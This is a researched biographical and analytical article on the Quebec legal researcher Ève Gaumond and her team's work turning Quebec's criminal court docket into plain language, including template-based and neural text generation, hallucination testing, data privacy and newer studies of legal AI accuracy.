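# Ève Gaumond: career and research in law and artificial intelligence

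## Training, posts and collaborators

Ève Gaumond (also spelled Eve) is a Quebec legal researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI), access to court information and human rights. She is a member of the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar. In October 2024 she was a doctoral candidate in law at Université de Montréal, supervised by Catherine Régis, a professor of health law and AI governance. The latest dated source for her post is *Eve Gaumond*, a profile on the website of a health law research chair at the university, updated on 11 October 2024. She may since have finished the doctorate or taken another post.

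Before Montréal, she was at Université Laval in Quebec City, where she worked with computer scientists on software that turns the abbreviations in Quebec's criminal court register into sentences a non-lawyer can read. She has also written about AI regulation, mainly for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

### Law studies at Laval

Gaumond holds a bachelor's degree in law, though the evidence is indirect. For *Evaluating Legal Accuracy of Neural Generators on the Generation of Criminal Court Dockets Description* (2022), Garneau, Gaumond and colleagues asked three people with legal knowledge to score their software's output. They describe one of the three as a coauthor, a woman with a bachelor's degree in law who worked mainly on the legal side of the project. Only Gaumond fits this description, since two of the other three authors are computer scientists and the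 third, the law professor Pierre-Luc Déziel, took his first degree in political science and philosophy. The paper does not give the university or year of her degree.

Gaumond's master's thesis, *Comprendre le plumitif* ("Understanding the docket"), is in CorpusUL, Laval's online repository. It examines the clarity of digital court information and includes a study in which 20 participants tried out the team's software. She very probably finished writing it by the winter of 2022–2023. The catalogue entry gives no year of deposit, but it is dated 14 February 2023, and the thesis is on the reading list in Cyberjustice Lab's *Using AI to Make Quebec's Criminal Docket Clearer* (2022), the programme of an online workshop on 28 November 2022. The organisers last edited that programme early in 2023. The catalogue entry names no supervisor. Déziel is the most likely candidate, as the only law professor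 among her coauthors at Laval, but this is an inference.

It is unclear when Gaumond was admitted to the bar. The October 2024 profile lists her as a member but gives no year. Her biography in the 2022 workshop programme does not mention the bar, but it is only three sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that she had not yet been admitted.

### The docket

This research centres on the docket (*plumitif* in French), the register where Quebec's courts officially record each step in a case. It began as a tool for court clerks. *Online Legal Information Platforms*, which describes an earlier research project on access to the docket, says it is now a computerised public register of civil and criminal cases. Gaumond's work concerns the criminal side.

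A criminal entry identifies the accused and the other participants in the case, including the judge, clerk and lawyers. It gives the time and place of the various steps, along with the charges, pleas, verdicts and any sentence. Beauchemin, Garneau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generating Intelligible Plumitifs Descriptions* that it also contains dates of birth, addresses and criminal histories, so the register is sensitive as well as public.

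The docket entries consist almost entirely of abbreviations and section numbers from the Criminal Code of Canada, which has about 1,500 provisions, so readers have to look up the offences elsewhere. The penalties are even harder to understand. For example, "TC 75 HS DEL 12 MS" appears to mean 75 hours of community work (*travaux communautaires*) within 12 months. Even experienced lawyers have told researchers that they sometimes have trouble understanding the docket.

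Anyone can consult the docket free of charge at a courthouse. The Société québécoise d'information juridique (SOQUIJ), a public body that distributes Quebec legal information, provides online access for a fee. Its customers can search by name, and SOQUIJ's *Mini guide Plumitifs* (2024) gives step-by-step instructions for finding one individual's criminal files. SOQUIJ was also a partner in the Laval research.

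Lawyers and litigants need the docket to follow a case, and people who represent themselves in court have the most trouble with it. Journalists rely on it for legal reporting. Insurers and employers use it for background checks, and Garneau and colleagues mention citizens who were harmed because an insurer misread their entry.

Other Quebec researchers had documented these difficulties before Gaumond's team built its software. Their project, the "Accessible Plumitif", was one of 20 in a consortium on access to law and justice. Pierre Noreau, a law professor at Université de Montréal, directed the consortium on a federal grant for 2016–2022, and SOQUIJ was a partner there too. Alexandra Parada had researched docket access since 2018. Gaumond, Noreau and Parada discussed why the docket is so hard to use on the opening panel of the November 2022 workshop.

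### The team at Laval

Gaumond's first collaborators came from Laval's law and computer science departments. Several had ties to OBVIA, a Quebec-based international observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology. Déziel co-directed OBVIA's research area on law, cyberjustice and cybersecurity, and the computer scientist Nicolas Garneau was an affiliated researcher. Gaumond gave an observatory e-mail address in the 2020 and 2022 papers, so she was affiliated with it by November 2020.

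Déziel brought expertise in privacy law to the team. He studied at McGill University and Sciences Po Paris and wrote his doctorate at Université de Montréal's public law research centre. He researches how technology affects the right to privacy, a pressing matter for a team that planned to process court records containing names and addresses. He also connected the group to Montréal through ACT, a research programme of Université de Montréal's Cyberjustice Laboratory, where he was in charge of a project on the use of judicial data. The programme's French name translates roughly as "empowering justice actors through cyberjustice". Gaumond, Garneau and Beauchemin (2020) gave an early public presentation of the docket work, *Intelligibility of Digital Court Records The Criminal Docket Experience*, at ACT's annual meeting in June 2020.

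Garneau was the computer scientist who worked with Gaumond most often. In 2022 he was a doctoral candidate at Laval with years of experience in software development and data engineering. He specialises in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and particularly in extracting information from documents and generating text automatically. David Beauchemin was first author of the 2020 paper, which introduced the team's web application. He, Garneau and Gaumond share credit as equal contributors, which is unusual for a law student on a computer science paper and suggests that she did more than give legal advice.

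The group's other two members, Luc Lamontagne and Richard Khoury, are also computer scientists. Lamontagne coauthored all three of the team's technical papers, and he and Garneau also devised an automatic measure of how well a generated text matches the data it was generated from. Khoury coauthored the 2020 paper and *CriminalBART* (Garneau, Gaumond and colleagues, 2021), which presents a French-language model for criminal law.

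The computer scientists had two ways to generate sentences with software. One was to use templates, where a person writes a sentence with gaps, such as "[name] pleaded [plea]", and the software fills them from the docket. The wording is stiff, but every word comes from either the person who wrote the template or the data. The 2020 application relies mainly on templates.

A neural text generator learns from examples. Developers usually train a network first on a large body of general text, so that it picks up the patterns of the language, and then on docket data paired with descriptions of the same cases. During training, the software adjusts its numerical weights until its output is close to the examples. When it receives new docket data, it builds a description piece by piece from likely continuations. This method is more flexible than using prewritten sentences, but also harder to control.

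The main danger is hallucination, meaning a fact in the generated text that does not appear in the data the software received. A generator might add a charge that nobody laid, or a guilty plea that the accused never entered. If a docket entry records drug trafficking and the description mentions heroin, that is a hallucination even if the accused did sell heroin. Such an error would be a nuisance in many uses of AI, but in a description of someone's criminal record it could lose that person a job.

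### The move to Montréal

Gaumond's July 2022 conference paper with Garneau gives her affiliation as Laval's Faculty of Law. By the workshop that November, she was a research fellow at Université de Montréal, at both its public law research centre and the Canada Research Chair on Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy. She probably moved between those dates but could have moved a little earlier, because authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the work.

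Lawfare's undated author profile, *Eve Gaumond*, does not reflect the move and still describes her as a graduate student at Laval and an OBVIA affiliate who works on access to judicial information. The same text appears below *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights* (Gaumond and Régis, 2023), published on 27 January 2023, two months after the workshop programme listed her in Montréal. Lawfare most likely reused an older biography. The description of her as a Laval student may have been partly correct in January 2023, if the university had not yet formally awarded her master's degree. By October 2024, when she was a doctoral candidate in Montréal, it was out of date.

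With the move, Régis became her main collaborator. Régis holds a chair in health law and policy, and much of her recent work is on how governments and international bodies should handle AI. According to *Catherine Régis*, her profile at the Montréal AI research consortium IVADO, she became co-chair in 2022 of the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, which has 29 member states. She joined IVADO's management in January 2024 and also co-directs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Gaumond's earlier coauthors knew privacy law and language software, and Régis added experience of international policy. The two articles that she and Gaumond published in January 2023 are about human rights and AI in general and don't focus on court records. They are the Lawfare article and *Assessing the Impacts of AI on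 Human Rights* (Régis and Gaumond, 2023), which appeared in the Canadian legal magazine *National*.

In her doctorate, Gaumond is looking for responsible ways to use AI to prepare university students for the problems of this century. Her profile mentions climate change, new technologies and the decline of democracy and human rights. She links the subject to her own plans, since she coaches sports and hopes to turn that interest into a career teaching law. The profile contains no results from the doctorate, so it is too early to say how she would distinguish responsible from irresponsible uses of AI in teaching.

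Since her years at Laval, she has spoken on the same broader interests at the United Nations Internet Governance Forum, for which her profile lists Kyoto and Taipei as locations, and at the Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression in Ottawa. She has also spoken at a student forum that France's École Polytechnique hosted for the U7+ Alliance, a group of more than 50 universities. Régis led the alliance's working group on responsible digital innovation and AI from 2020 to 2024.

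### Publications

Gaumond says that she wants to reach computer scientists, policymakers, practitioners and the general public as well as legal scholars, and her choice of venues reflects this. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on computing and language, lists her conference papers from 2020 and 2022 on her author page, *Eve Gaumond*. She was writing for a general audience by June 2021, when *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gaumond, 2021) introduced Lawfare's readers to the European Union's proposed regulation on AI.

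| Date | Authors | Work | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Beauchemin and colleagues | *Generating Intelligible Plumitifs Descriptions* | 13th International Conference on Natural Language Generation |
| February 2021 | Garneau and colleagues | *CriminalBART* | Submitted to the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law |
| June 2021 | Gaumond | *Artificial Intelligence Act* | Lawfare |
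| July 2022 | Garneau and colleagues | *Evaluating Legal Accuracy of Neural Generators* | 15th International Conference on Natural Language Generation |
| By winter 2022–2023 | Gaumond | *Comprendre le plumitif* | Master's thesis, Université Laval |
| January 2023 | Gaumond and Régis | *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights* | Lawfare |
| January 2023 | Régis and Gaumond | *Assessing the Impacts of AI on Human Rights* | *National* |

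Gaumond and Garneau also wrote a French-language text that sets out five questions about using AI to make the criminal docket clearer. It is on the Cyberjustice Lab workshop's reading list and is probably their 2021 work that the 2022 conference paper cites on the harm from misread entries.

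## Putting Quebec's criminal docket into plain language

### The right to understand a public record

The docket software began with a legal argument by Beauchemin and colleagues that court information must be understandable as well as available. Canadian case law gives the public a right to this information, and the team identifies two purposes behind that right: people can scrutinise and criticise the courts, and they can learn how the courts work. A record serves neither purpose if the reader can't understand it.

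The right of access is well established. Perrault and Bernheim (2023), in *L’accès aux procédures judiciaires*, trace the right to examine and criticise the courts' work back to at least the 14th century. They add that the Supreme Court of Canada treats public access as a constitutional rule and a part of access to justice. The Laval team itself extends this right from access to intelligibility, and it cites no ruling that requires the extension. A government could reply that its duty ends once it opens the register, since lawyers and journalists can explain the contents. The team's best answer is that people face an overload of court information online, and litigants already have great difficulty finding what is relevant to their case.

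Litigants who can't read the docket may not know which court is handling their case or what stage it has reached. For people who undergo background checks, the problem is how someone else reads the entry, and Beauchemin and colleagues worry about employers who screen job applicants. Plain language reduces the risk of misreading, but it doesn't help applicants when an employer correctly understands an old charge and rejects them for it. It may even make such rejections easier.

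### From abbreviations to sentences

The software first splits a docket into three parts: the accused, the plaintiff and the charges. The layout is regular enough for simple rules to do this. For example, the string "ACC." marks the accused. These rules made no mistakes in the team's data. Splitting also helps with the next step, because the extraction model uses only a few words on either side of an item.

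That model finds and labels nine types of item: addresses, charges, dates, decisions, laws, organisations, people, pleas and penalties. The team annotated 816 dockets by hand from the eight court districts with the most cases over the previous five years. They used about 80% of the dockets to train the model and the rest to test it.

The model's average F1 score was 0.965. F1 combines precision, the share of the labelled items that are correct, with recall, the share of the items actually present that the model finds:

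F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1, and low precision or recall reduces it. For penalties, precision was 0.916 and recall was 0.924, which gives an F1 of 0.920. Under the team's strict scoring, one missing word made the whole item wrong. Pleas scored 1.000 and dates 0.996, while laws (0.904) and organisations (0.910) scored lowest. Penalties, the hardest part of the docket for readers, had the third-lowest score.

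The software then puts the extracted items into sentence patterns. The team derived 66 of these by hand from a sample of dockets, and a legal expert wrote the rules, especially those for penalties. Beauchemin and colleagues don't name the expert, but Gaumond and Déziel were the only authors from the law faculty, so the expert was probably one of them.

The software uses 14 patterns for pleas and decisions. A plea is either guilty or not guilty, and a decision takes one of 12 forms, each with its own fixed wording. For instance, the software always translates the abbreviation "n-resp.tr.ment" as a verdict of not criminally responsible on account of mental disorder. Penalties require 50 patterns because a judge can combine prison, fines, community work, probation and other orders in one case. The software sorts the orders by type and looks for the one pattern that fits the combination.

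The docket identifies charges only by section number, so the software looks up the title of each section in a searchable file of 1,518 provisions, which the team made from the French text of the Criminal Code. CamemBERT, a French language model that can guess hidden words in a sentence, then chooses the preposition that joins the title to the words "[name] est accusé" ("[name] is accused"). It chose correctly for 84% of the 134 charge titles in the data. A wrong preposition makes the sentence clumsy but doesn't change the offence. A more serious flaw is that the software ignores the second section number in a charge, because that number usually makes the charge more specific.

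The table follows an invented and simplified case, in which Paul Roy pleads not guilty to assault and a judge convicts him.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw entry | ACC. ROY PAUL; 266; NON COUP.; COUPABLE 14-03-2019; TC 40 HS DEL 6 MS |
| Splitting | "ACC." marks the part about the accused; the remaining items belong to the charges |
| Extraction | Person: Paul Roy. Charge: section 266. Plea: not guilty. Decision: guilty, 14 March 2019. Penalty: community work, 40 hours, within 6 months |
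| Criminal Code title | *Voies de fait* (assault) |
| Preposition | *Paul Roy est accusé **de** voies de fait* |
| Finished text, in English | "Paul Roy is accused of assault. He pleaded not guilty. The court found him guilty on 14 March 2019. He must do 40 hours of community work within 6 months." |

### Why the team chose fixed patterns

Beauchemin and colleagues decided not to rely on neural text generators because even GPT-3, one of the best language models of the time, sometimes hallucinated and could carry hidden biases. For the same reason, they limited CamemBERT to filling one gap in a sentence, and it does not determine names, charges or outcomes.

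They also cite Puzikov and Gurevych, who found in 2018 that patterns could match a neural model at writing restaurant descriptions. Publishers were already using similar software for weather, financial and football reports. But these subjects are easier than criminal penalties. A restaurant has only a handful of features to describe, while judges can combine orders in ways that no one has written a pattern for.

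Fixed patterns also repeat any mistake their author makes. The paper's sample pattern for the accused gives the person's name, date of birth and address, and states that the person "a commis une infraction" ("committed an offence") on a date taken from the charge. The accused may later be acquitted, but Beauchemin and colleagues describe no rule that changes the wording when that happens, and 64 of the 66 patterns cover pleas, decisions and penalties, which leaves little room for one. If the application used this sentence for everyone, it told readers that acquitted people had committed offences. That error is as serious as the ones the team wanted to avoid, even though no neural network was involved.

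### How often the software failed

The team reports average error rates of 13% for extraction, where the model missed or mislabelled something in the docket, and 5% for generation, where no pattern fitted the data. The paper gives these rates by district, and multiplying them by the number of dockets shows how few cases they are based on.

| District | Dockets tested | Extraction errors | Generation errors |
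|---|---|---|---|
| Chicoutimi | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gatineau | 15 | 1 (6.7%) | 1 (6.7%) |
| Granby | 18 | 6 (33.3%) | 1 (5.6%) |
| Longueuil | 17 | 1 (5.9%) | 0 |
| Montréal | 65 | 9 (13.8%) | 6 (9.2%) |
| Québec | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sherbrooke | 12 | 3 (25.0%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| Trois-Rivières | 13 | 2 (15.4%) | 0 |
| Total | 167 | 22 (13%) | 9 (5%) |

The paper's appendix gives the test set as 165 dockets, with 13 from Gatineau instead of 15, but the difference barely affects the rates. Some dockets may have had both kinds of error, so between 22 and 31 of the 167 (13% to 19%) had at least one.

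Most extraction errors concerned the plaintiff. Organisations appear under many names in Granby and Sherbrooke, and the model often failed to recognise them. Generation errors came mainly from unusual combinations of penalties. The differences between districts are hard to interpret because the samples are small. Québec had no errors in 18 dockets, but that could easily happen by chance even if the true error rate there were 10%.

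The team counted an error when the software failed to produce the paragraph on the accused, the plaintiff or the charges. They did not grade the text, so a paragraph with a wrong or missing detail could still pass. Such mistakes were probably common, because an average docket contains about 31 labelled items and the model's recall scores imply that it missed roughly one item for every two dockets.

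The error rates also don't measure whether readers understand the descriptions. A description can be complete and correct and still confuse a litigant, and the 2020 paper includes no test with users.

### What readers made of it

Gaumond took up that question in the 20-person study for her master's thesis, *Comprendre le plumitif*. She found that the software mainly made the docket easier to read, and that people still had trouble understanding what it meant. She states this firmly in the French abstract but more cautiously in the English one, where she concludes that the application "might be falling short".

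According to one sample description in the 2020 paper, a man received a 30-day prison term, had already spent 39 days in custody before his trial, was credited with 9 days and had 21 left to serve. The sentences are short and the subtraction is correct, but a reader without legal training may well wonder why 39 days in custody counted for only 9, or why the man had to go back to prison. The software can't explain the rule or the judge's decision behind the abbreviations it spells out.

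Twenty participants are enough to reveal common problems. If one reader in ten has trouble with a certain phrase, a group of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one such reader. But the group is too small for precise estimates. If 12 out of 20 people understood a description, the true share among similar readers could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The docket's users also range from lawyers to people with no legal knowledge, and one small group can't represent them all. The study is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. Gaumond had helped build the application she was assessing, so she had little reason to understate its benefits, which makes the finding of a gap more credible.

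The thesis also justifies access to court information somewhat differently from the 2020 paper, which cited public scrutiny and education. Gaumond now argues that the main purpose of access is to build citizens' confidence in the justice system, and that this requires the information to be intelligible. By that standard, her team's application had solved only the easier part of the problem. She wants intelligibility to get more attention as courts move their records online.

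One way to measure the harder half is to test functional literacy, the ability to understand a text well enough to use it. A tester might ask participants whether the accused still has time to serve, or when a surcharge is due, and then compare their answers for the raw docket and the description. Speakers at the Cyberjustice Lab workshop in November 2022 were due to present studies of this kind on the docket, court forms and privacy policies. The organisers also wanted developers to consult the people affected at several points during a project, arguing that tools built without them tend to fail.

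Gaumond and Garneau had already treated the value of AI here as an open question in a 2021 *Lex Electronica* article, which offers five questions for thinking about its use on the criminal docket. The workshop organisers assigned the article for a panel called "The right solution for the right problem", which was to compare the latest language models with older technology and consider how AI could work alongside better page design and human help. Gaumond's results suggest that human help matters, since a person can answer follow-up questions that a fixed description leaves open.

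### Keeping the data private

The team did not publish the 816 dockets. Beauchemin and colleagues base this decision on practical obscurity, the protection a public record has when it takes time, travel or money to obtain. Anyone can look up a docket, but few people will visit a courthouse or pay SOQUIJ to look up hundreds. A downloadable dataset would remove these obstacles and let strangers search the records or combine them with other information about the same people.

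The paper supports this with several cases of harm:

- A security lapse on an American municipal court's website led to more than 270 cases of identity theft.
- Extortionists used data from the websites of SOQUIJ and the Canadian Legal Information Institute, until Canada's privacy commissioner intervened.
- The US federal courts' online records exposed cooperating defendants and undercover agents, which contributed to the intimidation of witnesses.
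- Court information online has led to discrimination in employment and housing.

The extortion case is the most relevant because it involved Canadian court information that was already public. The identity thefts are a weaker comparison because they followed a security failure rather than a deliberate release. Canadian privacy law restricts the use of court records for purposes such as marketing, but the team did not think it protected people enough. They were working on their own framework for managing personal information in court records and presented the decision as provisional.

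Because the dockets are secret, outsiders can't check the annotations, reproduce the F1 scores or test a rival system on the same cases. The team released its searchable version of the Criminal Code, which helps others build similar software but not verify the team's own.

Perrault and Bernheim describe broader harms of practical obscurity. When they tried to get court records in Quebec, they met delays, fees, outdated search engines and registry staff who misunderstood the access rules. They argue that these barriers keep universities and community groups from doing useful work. Studies of court files have exposed inequalities that the courts produce, and community groups' analysis of the files is the most reliable way to learn what happens in mental health cases, where hearings are closed. Practical obscurity protects accused people from nosy employers, but it also makes the courts harder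 to scrutinize, and such scrutiny was one of the team's reasons for wanting access.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Perrault and Bernheim want researchers to be able to consult records, which doesn't require publishing names and addresses online. The Laval team has strong reasons against a public download, but those reasons are much weaker against sharing the data with vetted researchers under a confidentiality agreement. Beauchemin and colleagues do not discuss that option.

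The same privacy concern shaped the web application, which held no dockets of its own. Users had to obtain a docket themselves and paste it into a text box to get a description, so nobody could use the application to browse other people's records. But it could not stop an employer from pasting in an applicant's docket, and the paper doesn't explain whether the application kept the text users entered.

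### Whether anyone uses it

The team made the application available in 2020, but there is no sign that a court or SOQUIJ adopted it. Two years later, the Cyberjustice Lab workshop used it as a starting point for discussion, and the workshop programme does not mention a public rollout. The old register was still in use in July 2025, when Gouvernement du Québec (2025) drew figures on criminal cases from a system called "Plumitif M013".

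An official replacement for the application doesn't seem to exist either, although the evidence is incomplete. Comité d'action's *Répertoire d'initiatives liées à l'intelligence artificielle (l'IA) dans les tribunaux judiciaires* is a directory of AI projects in Canadian courts, current to 27 February 2026. Its entry for the Superior Court of Quebec describes a pilot of chatbots that help judges with legal research, drafting and translation. The court limited the chatbots' ability to summarise information to avoid hallucinations, a caution much like the Laval team's in 2020. The directory covers projects run by courts and tribunals, so it could miss a tool from SOQUIJ.

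Quebec currently relies on staff to explain its confusing docket. SOQUIJ's *Pour consulter les plumitifs* directs people who want their own docket to the Info Justice centres, where staff will find and interpret it for free. SOQUIJ mentions no similar help for people who look up someone else's record, so an employer or insurer may still have to interpret an entry without help.

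## Testing whether neural text generators are accurate enough for court records

### One title for four offences

The 2020 application described each charge by the title of its section in the Criminal Code, but some sections cover more than one offence. Section 348(1), on breaking and entering, covers four: breaking in with intent to commit a crime, breaking in and committing one, breaking out after committing one, and breaking out after entering with intent to commit one. The application described all four as "Breaking and entering with intent, committing offence or breaking out."

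Garneau and colleagues point out that these offences differ in severity. A burglar who breaks in to commit a robbery, regrets it and leaves empty-handed can expect a lighter sentence than one who goes through with it. An employer who reads the shared title can't tell which of these a job applicant did. Adding the wording of the exact paragraph to the title would have made the sentences too long to understand easily, so the team turned to neural text generators, hoping for short and exact descriptions. In 2022 they tested whether the output was accurate enough for real use.

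### The training data and the three models

Gaumond had coauthored Plum2Text, the dataset used in this experiment, and CriminelBART, the most specialised model. The papers on both appeared in the proceedings of the 2021 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law.

Plum2Text pairs docket data with short descriptions derived from the judgments in the same cases. It has 2,300 examples, but common offences such as impaired driving and assault dominate. In early trials, models often wrote about those offences whatever the docket contained. The team therefore kept at most five examples per provision, which left 1,602. They used 931 of these for training.

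Using judgments creates another problem, because they contain facts that the docket does not. *Trainable Ranking Models to Evaluate the Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Neural Generator* (Garneau and Lamontagne, 2021) includes a Plum2Text example in which the docket data cite the section on sexual interference with a child under 16. The matching description adds that the victim was the accused's stepdaughter. Another description states that the cannabis in a possession case weighed 0.61 grams. A model trained on these pairs learns to add details that are missing from its input, so the dataset probably caused some of the hallucinations that the team later counted.

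The team trained three generators that had increasing amounts of prior training. The first was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, with about 3 million parameters (adjustable weights) and no prior training. The second, BARThez, had 139 million parameters and prior training on general French. The third, CriminelBART, is a version of BARThez with further training on criminal law texts. All three are very small by current standards, and each took less than an hour to train on a desktop computer.

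### Who scored the descriptions

The test used 89 inputs. Of these, 64 contained one item from a docket, such as a charge, and 17 contained two. The other eight combined a charge, a plea and a verdict, and the team made them by hand because the test data contained no such combinations. Each model described every input, which produced 267 descriptions. Three annotators with legal training scored the descriptions without knowing which model had written each one.

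Two annotators were second-year law students, and the third was a coauthor, evidently Gaumond. She had not seen the models or their output before, but she was not independent of the test. She had helped decide what counted as an error by advising on the scoring guidelines, and she had also tried the guidelines out first and helped introduce the students to the task.

Agreement among the annotators was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They therefore applied the guidelines consistently, though lawyers outside the project might judge the descriptions differently. Gaumond's scores give no sign that she favoured the team's own model, CriminelBART. She gave it an average of 6.3, while the students gave it 6.8 and 7.0. Without her scores, its average would rise from 6.7 to 6.9 and the ranking of the models would stay the same.

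### The legal accuracy scale

Legal accuracy here means how closely a description matches the charge, plea and verdict in the docket. The annotator first chooses one of three bands.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | Right provision | Impaired driving described as impaired driving |
| 2–5 | Related but wrong provision | Possession of drugs described as possession of weapons |
| 1 | Unrelated provision | Drug trafficking described as mischief |

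The annotator then takes off one point for each hallucination and one for each omission, such as a missing plea or section number. The annotator takes off two points for each confusion, such as reporting a guilty plea as not guilty, because it replaces a true fact with a false one. Errors can't move a description into a lower band, so any text with the right provision gets at least 6.

In one of CriminelBART's failures, the input cited section 348(1)(b), breaking in and committing an offence, and named the offence as sexual assault. According to the output, the defendant broke into a dwelling-house intending to commit an offence. Garneau and colleagues identify four problems: the text leaves out the sexual assault, invents the dwelling-house, invents a date and place, and gives the wrong section number. They don't report the output's score. At one point per problem, it would fall from 10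 to 6, the lowest possible score, so a further error such as an invented guilty plea would not lower it.

The description arguably belongs in the lower band because it mentions only an intention, whereas section 348(1)(b) applies to people who actually commit an offence after breaking in. The guidelines give this mix-up as an example of a related but wrong provision. The score would then start at 5, and the four errors would lower it to 2, the band's minimum. One careful annotator could therefore give the text a 6 and another a 2. Garneau and colleagues do not list the mix-up among the four problems, although this distinction was their reason for trying neural generators.

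The scale also treats minor and serious errors alike. In another case, the accused had pleaded guilty to breaking in with intent, and CriminelBART added that the building was a home. That error lowers the score by one point, so the text could still score 9, even though courts give longer sentences for breaking into homes. BARThez's description of the same case added several assaults and an escape from custody, but it could still have scored 6 for getting the break-in right.

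### Results

| Model | All inputs | One item | Two items | Charge, plea and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| BARThez | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| CriminelBART | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Prior knowledge helped, as the team had expected. But the overall average overstates CriminelBART's performance, because 72% of the inputs contained only one item. Its average fell to 4.5 on inputs with a charge, a plea and a verdict, as in a real docket line. There were only eight of these inputs, all handmade, which is too few for a precise estimate, but they were the closest the experiment came to real use. The drop surprised the team, who had thought pleas and verdicts would be easy to add because they take few forms.

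The models also did badly on provisions that were missing from the training data. Garneau and colleagues report scores for eight of these, and CriminelBART averaged 2.0 or less on five, including cruelty to animals and aiding suicide. It scored 7.3 on impaired driving, but the training data contained an older, repealed section on the same offence. It also scored 4.6 on an obscenity charge that resembled others in the training data. Its only convincing success was a score of 8.7 on committing an offence for a criminal organisation. These failures matter because readers are most likely to rely on the description when a charge is rare and unfamiliar.

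Some errors come from the docket itself. The impaired driving provision covers alcohol, drugs or a combination, and the docket doesn't record which applied. The models always mentioned alcohol alone, and the annotators were unsure whether to count this as an error.

The experiment left out the 2020 application, so there is no direct evidence that CriminelBART described charges better than the software it was meant to improve.

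### What an average of 6.7 means

Garneau and colleagues conclude from the average of 6.7 that CriminelBART makes two or three factual mistakes per description. This would be roughly right if every description had the right provision and lost points only for individual errors. But the average combines separate bands. A generator that wrote 63% perfect descriptions and 37% about unrelated crimes would get the same result:

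0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 1 ≈ 6.7

In an extreme case, most of a generator's descriptions would have no errors and the rest would be worthless. CriminelBART was not that extreme, but its scores had a standard deviation of 2.6, which is wide for a ten-point scale. The floors also hide errors, so the average doesn't support the estimate of two or three errors. A count of descriptions in each band, with the errors in each, would have been more useful. Either pattern of errors would be unacceptable in a criminal record, so the case against releasing CriminelBART doesn't depend on the estimate.

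The team also looked for an automatic measure to replace the annotators, who each needed eight hours. The best was RANK, which Garneau and Lamontagne had devised. It was least reliable for CriminelBART, the model that mattered most, where its correlation with the human scores was only 0.40, compared with 0.81 for the LSTM.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Garneau and colleagues concluded that CriminelBART was not ready, arguing that the required accuracy depends on what a system is for. CriminelBART was meant to reduce the mistakes people make when they read the docket. Wrong descriptions defeat that purpose and can expose people to discrimination over crimes they didn't commit.

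They declined to set a pass mark, even one as high as 9.5, and called for a risk assessment of each use instead. That is sensible, because a text can score 9 on their scale and still contain a serious error. But if the aim is to reduce readers' mistakes, their argument also requires a comparison with how often people misread the original docket, which they didn't measure.

The team doubted that neural generators would ever be accurate enough without human oversight. They suggested that CriminelBART could draft descriptions of the Criminal Code's provisions for court clerks to correct, because people are unlikely to write them all from scratch. The main objection, which the team also raised, is that clerks are already busy and won't adopt a tool that feels like extra work.

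The strength of this objection depends on how often clerks would have to make corrections. At 15 minutes each, checking one description for each of the 1,518 provisions in the 2020 application's file would take about 380 hours. Fixed patterns could then add the plea and verdict. The checking would be a substantial job, but clerks would do it only once, apart from amendments to the Code, whereas they would have to keep correcting a new text for every docket. Garneau and colleagues don't estimate the work for either approach.

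### Evidence from newer models

A year later, two of the four authors, Garneau and Lamontagne, partly fixed the problem with unfamiliar provisions by changing how CriminelBART chooses its words. In *Guided Beam Search to Improve Generalization in Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation* (2023), the software builds several candidate sentences at once and favours those that two additional models estimate to have the fewest omissions and hallucinations. On 45 provisions that were rare or absent in the training data, the average legal accuracy score rose from 3.9 to 7.4, which still usually means the right provision with some errors. Agreement among the three new annotators was lower, at 0.69.

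Much larger models have since matched or beaten lawyers on some legal tasks. In an October 2025 test of legal research by the evaluation company Vals AI, AI products scored 74–78% and lawyers 69%, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American law professors compared anonymous answers to students' questions about contracts. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to learning, against 12.06% of those by professors. These results undermine any assumption that text written by people is automatically safer. But the professors' preferences don't measure how often the answers were wrong, and a docket description with the wrong verdict is unusable however well it is written.

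Tests in which the software works from legal texts are closer to the docket task. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems that retrieve passages of law and answer questions from them. The best used GPT-5, a 2025 model. At least one claim was unsupported or contradicted in 8.3% of its answers on French-language civil law and 20.1% of its answers on the EU's data protection regulation. The French figure may be too low, because the paper's count of contradicted claims alone is higher, at 16.6%. Even at 8.3% per charge, a person with five charges would have a 35% chance of at least one faulty description, assuming the errors were independent.

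*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found hallucinations in 14.8% of references to laws and 66.9% of references to precedents. Every model hallucinated less when given the relevant legal text. Docket software is well placed to benefit, since it can look up the provision and doesn't need precedents. A current model would very probably do much better than CriminelBART, but none of these studies tested one on Quebec's docket.

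However, newer models are not always more reliable. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched case citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also cite lawyers who said they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations carefully, which suggests that busy clerks might let errors through too.

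Models still tend to give a wrong answer when they should give none. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models to identify the legal holding for which an American court had cited a case. Demir removed the correct holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, which made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative models, most of them recent and low-cost, picked a wrong holding in 38–86% of those questions. CriminelBART made a similar mistake when it described an unfamiliar charge as a common crime.

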